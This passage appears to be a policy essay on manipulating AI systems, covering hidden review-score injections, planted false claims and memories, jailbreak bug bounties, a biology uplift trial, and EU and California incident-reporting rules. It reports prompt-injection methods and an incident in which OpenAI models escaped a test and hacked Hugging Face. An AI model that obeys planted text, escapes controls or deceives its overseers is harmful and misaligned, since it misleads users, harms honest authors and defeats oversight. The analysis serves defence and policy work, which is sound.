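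The trap caught hundreds of reviewers, so an author's hidden instruction had a reasonable chance of reaching an AI. It is less certain that the instruction would have worked. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user specifically asked the AI for criticism. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that models differ widely and that some remain highly vulnerable.

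If a hidden instruction works, it harms honest authors who lose a place at a conference, much as the doctored CV harmed an honest applicant. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 real examples of planted instructions that promoted job candidates.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it any instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing the science raised their AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. In other tests, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers that reported no real experiments. Software that looks for hidden text would not flag either kind of paper.

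### False claims without instructions

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed in early 2026 how easily a false claim can spread through AI search. He published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claim within 24 hours.

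The obscure subject probably helped, because few if any other pages contradicted him. Germain thinks AI search is much more reliable on a topic like Plato's main ideas, where a huge number of sources agree. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the AI kept naming Germain as the champion. Germain attributes this partly to the other pages that had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false.

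Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the manufacturer had put online. He also cites research showing that when people looked for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first in roughly 44 percent of cases. These posts may be sincere, but a reader who knew the source would probably discount them.

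The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims, is a political example of planted claims. Such a network can publish the same story many times, and Germain's experience suggests that this repetition could make an AI more likely to accept a false claim, though one joke about hot dogs is weak evidence. The network spreads disinformation, but publishing it for an AI to find is not prompt hacking.

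Defensive software can search for text that gives an AI instructions, as Google's scan did, but a false claim looks like any other sentence. To detect one, a chatbot has to compare it with other sources or have evidence that the site is unreliable. Some planted text combines the two methods. Khodayari and colleagues found 542 instructions, all on two sites, that tried to make an AI cite a particular source. These are prompt hacks, but their purpose is to make people believe whatever the source claims.

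### Why the reader does not notice

Someone who receives a manipulated answer usually sees nothing unusual in it. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 87 percent of the planted instructions were invisible to people visiting the page. Some were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, and others were in tiny or faint text. Readers also have no unmanipulated answer for comparison, so a planted recommendation looks the same to them as one a company has earned.

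Links to sources help readers catch false claims less than they should. Someone who finds Germain's article through an ordinary search can see that he is both its author and the hot dog champion it names. An AI answer may repeat the claim without that context, and Germain says that people seldom open the links. When they do, the claim can be hard to find on the page or missing. A careful reader might still catch a false claim by opening the links, but would probably not see a hidden instruction even on the right page.

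With a planted memory, the bad advice can come weeks after the click. Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, so a planted one is easy to remove. But users have to suspect something before they look, and deleting the memory does not undo what they have already done on the bad advice, such as signing a contract.

Planted text may also harm people who never see the AI system's answer. A company that loses a customer to a planted recommendation has no reason to connect the loss with a button on a rival's website, and an author whose paper is rejected in favor of one with hidden text sees only the rejection.

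The absence of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. It does not show that the harm is widespread either, since the models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests ignored nearly all the planted instructions. The companies that run the chatbots are best placed to find out, because they can ask their models the same question with and without the planted text and compare the answers.

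## How companies and laws rank these outcomes

Google pays rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who show that an attacker can turn one of its AI assistants against its user, but not to people who get a forbidden answer out of an assistant in their own session. These rewards put rough prices on different kinds of harm. Legislators also rank harms when they choose which incidents companies must report.

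### Google's price list

In October 2025 Google combined its rewards for AI flaws into one schedule. The top reward is $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $5,000 for model theft or flaws that help with phishing. The $30,000 in that title includes bonuses for exceptional reports.

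Google's reward schedule partly reflects how many people a flaw could reach. Reporting an attack on accounts earns $5,000 less for a standard product, such as the programming assistant Jules, than for a flagship one. The reason for ranking changes to an account above theft of its data is less obvious, since a user can often reverse a change but can't make stolen data private again. Perhaps Google reasons that an attacker who can act as the user can also do many other things, including stealing data.

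SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are outside Google's programme. Many attacks on accounts start with a prompt injection, but Google pays based on what an attack does rather than the technique it uses. Google's 2023 criteria made the same distinction. They covered injections that secretly changed a victim's account, and excluded jailbreaks "in your own session". They also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools.

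Google excludes jailbreaks from its rewards because of how it repairs them. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, write that the feedback buttons inside Google's products record details, such as the model version, that its safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model. The lack of a reward doesn't mean that Google considers every jailbreak harmless. Google said in an earlier post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, that it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks.

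The exclusion was still in force in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). They tried Google's feedback buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method, no acknowledgement and no way to follow up on a report.

Asking whose session a hack takes place in is a good test for pranks, but it works poorly for some worse outcomes. Someone can make a sexual image of a real person in their own session, and the image still injures the person it shows. The test also fails when the user is the victim, as the Raines say their son was.

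### Bounties for biology

OpenAI and Anthropic pay their largest known jailbreak rewards for biology jailbreaks, which Google's schedule leaves out. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 and made the temporary programme permanent. To win the reward, a researcher has to defeat a set biosafety challenge. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered at most $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

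OpenAI also has a public programme that is much more like Google's. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in March 2026 to reward, among other things, reports of attackers hijacking a user's AI agent or stealing data through it. Like Google's schedule, it excludes jailbreaks. For example, OpenAI will not reward rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine. The top payment is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, so the biology reward is almost seven times as large. This comparison slightly overstates the difference because OpenAI has a third programme for conventional security flaws.

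A hijacking must work at least half the time to count. The attack that leaked Grok users' chats worked in about 40 percent of attempts, so an equivalent flaw in ChatGPT would not qualify under this rule.

Google's rewards and the biology bounties price different things. An attack on a Google account would injure a user who already exists and already has something to lose. A biology jailbreak injures nobody unless someone wants to make a weapon, obtains the materials and succeeds with the model's help. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for it because the result could be a catastrophe. The usual way to compare the two is by expected loss:

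expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving a jailbreak open added a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected loss would be a tenth of a death, which most people would pay far more than $50,000 to prevent. However, nobody has a good estimate of the real probability. Bounties also depend on how long a flaw takes to find and how many people can look for it, so they are only a rough guide to the harm a company fears.

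### What a trial in a laboratory found

The best public evidence on the probability is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the second group had roughly the access that a jailbreak of those classifiers would give.

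Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group also did not do significantly better on any single task, though it came close on one, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI.

That is reassuring, but less so than it looks, because hardly anyone in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to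 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely. People with AI also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The models were harder to use than their test scores suggest. On one of the more difficult tasks, the models often gave wrong details, and a beginner could not tell. The group with AI and the group without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it less useful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

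A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times. Novices with and without AI scored about the same on one test, a long written virology exercise. Together, the studies suggest that the models of the time helped beginners answer questions much more than they helped them do the work by hand.

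Later models may well help more. The trial ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 came out only in its final weeks. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since reduced the kind of error that held people back, and that the public is getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

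The trial's tasks were in some ways easier than a real attacker's work. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before starting and judged results without knowing who had used AI, which leaves little room for a sponsor's influence.

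No trial can measure how many people would attempt such a thing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that some former members said they would use chemical or biological weapons. These reports are evidence of intent, but they don't show that the group is able to carry out such an attack.

The large biology bounties are therefore based more on what future models might do than on help that anyone has measured. That seems sensible, because a company needs to find the gaps in its safeguards before its models become capable enough for those gaps to matter.

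### Serious incidents in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, which enforces the rules on such models. A voluntary code of practice spells out how. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines for the first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
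- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model itself;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The order reflects urgency more than severity. A break-in must be reported sooner than a death, presumably because other organisations may still be able to protect themselves. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to require a report, so a company could not wait for a court to settle the question. The company must also explain in the report how the incident happened, including how anyone got round its safeguards. A user's bypass would therefore not excuse the company from reporting the incident.

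The next table shows how Google's schedule and the European duty would apply to the nine cases in the preceding sections if each had involved a Google product and happened in the EU under the current rules. The answers are judgements, since neither Google nor the AI Office has ruled on these cases.

| Case | Reward from Google | Serious incident in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pranks and Bing Chat's instructions | None | No |
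| Personal data and books from training data | Only for sensitive data that is not public, under the 2023 criteria | Perhaps, for personal data |
| EchoLeak | Up to $15,000 | Only if someone had used it |
| The Fable 5 bypass | None | No, without known harm |
| The spying campaign that used Claude | None | Yes, as a cyberattack |
| Sexual images from Microsoft's service | None for the images | Probably, as harm to health or rights |
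| Adam Raine's death | None | Yes, if there is reasonable suspicion |
| Health disinformation and conspiracy theories | None | Only if linked to serious harm |
| Text planted for AI systems | Some, for lasting manipulation of a victim's assistant | Only if linked to serious harm |

Google's bounty schedule and the European duty to report serious incidents hardly overlap. Google would pay most for EchoLeak, which the AI Office might never have heard about because nobody is known to have exploited it. The three cases most likely to count as serious incidents would earn a researcher nothing. The two systems differ partly because a bounty is meant to find flaws before anyone exploits them, whereas an incident report comes afterwards.

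Anthropic detected the spying campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it publicly about two months later, although it warned affected organisations sooner. Under the code, a first report would be due within five days, with updates every four weeks until the incident ended.

The duty is weakest for harm that no one can trace to a particular conversation. Someone who gives up a treatment because of a chatbot's misleading advice may die without anyone connecting the two, and the model's maker would have nothing to report. The problem with EchoLeak is different, because the flaw was in Microsoft's product and the duty falls on the model's maker. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a recent amendment gives the AI Office sole supervision of products whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms. That would cover ChatGPT, and Grok on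 X.

Article 73 of the Act separately requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins explain. This requirement will probably have little effect for now, because the European Parliament (2026) voted in June 2026 to postpone the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and few of the nine cases involved such systems.

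### Critical safety incidents in California

California's threshold is far higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Counsel Stack reproduces the definition, which covers four things:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
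2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious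 injury. Members of the public can also report incidents.

None of the nine cases seems to qualify. The spying campaign comes closest, but people chose the targets and approved the important steps, and there is no evidence of a billion dollars in damage. The Mexican breach doesn't qualify either, because a person directed it through more than a thousand prompts. Adam Raine's death falls far below the threshold of 50 people. His parents could argue that OpenAI had lost control of ChatGPT, but this would stretch the meaning of a phrase that seems to be about models acting on their own.

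Even a jailbreak that won OpenAI's $50,000 prize would count as a critical safety incident only after somebody had used it to hurt people on a large scale.

One part of SB 53's definition handles capability gain better than Anthropic's draft CJS scale does. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially the same form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already public, but companies whose models share a dangerous gap could not cite each other's chatbots.

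The high threshold can be defended on the grounds that the law is about catastrophes, and California has other laws for defective products and stolen files. But the law also failed to cover an event much closer to its purpose. In 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This was not prompt hacking, because no attacker tricked the models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, called this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

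The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. The law holds companies to their published safety commitments, but they can publish weaker ones, and nobody systematically checks whether they comply.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is too early to tell how much reporting California's requirement produces. The Office of Emergency Services' first report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

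### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Most jailbreaks fall below these legal thresholds, so the developer judges them. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found several universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, object to this. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release and has numerous personal contacts at others. Even so, in Gleave's experience, the companies listen but "contest severity", set their own timetables for fixing safeguards and never guarantee that they will act on a finding.

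Anthropic's terms confirm part of the complaint. The company decides payments using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants may not reveal a jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others.

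The claim that severity is contested is harder to check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not describe a particular dispute, perhaps because such agreements prevent it. Even a dispute would not show that the developer was wrong. Developers gain from a low rating, but whoever found the jailbreak gains from a high one, and FAR.AI's work depends on people taking jailbreaks seriously.

They report that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, since a record that a company knew of a risk could later help prove negligence. The Raine case makes this plausible because it depends heavily on when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. The European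 rules are meant to reduce that fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a plaintiff could still ask for the document.

Google answers part of the criticism by saying that it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a reward for each report the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 supports their argument, since it was ready within weeks of Amazon's report, though this quick fix had a downside for harmless requests.

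The companies have already made some changes voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept biology reports all year. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's biology and hacking programmes to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risks. Secrecy is also easier to justify in biology, because a company can repair software after a leak but cannot withdraw instructions for a weapon. That justifies hiding the dangerous answers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, but not permanently hiding the existence of a flaw that the company has fixed.

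They want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they propose an outside body that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company and set a limited period of secrecy. The software industry has had a similar body since 1988, CERT/CC, which coordinates the repair and disclosure of flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but AI companies do not have to respond to these reports.
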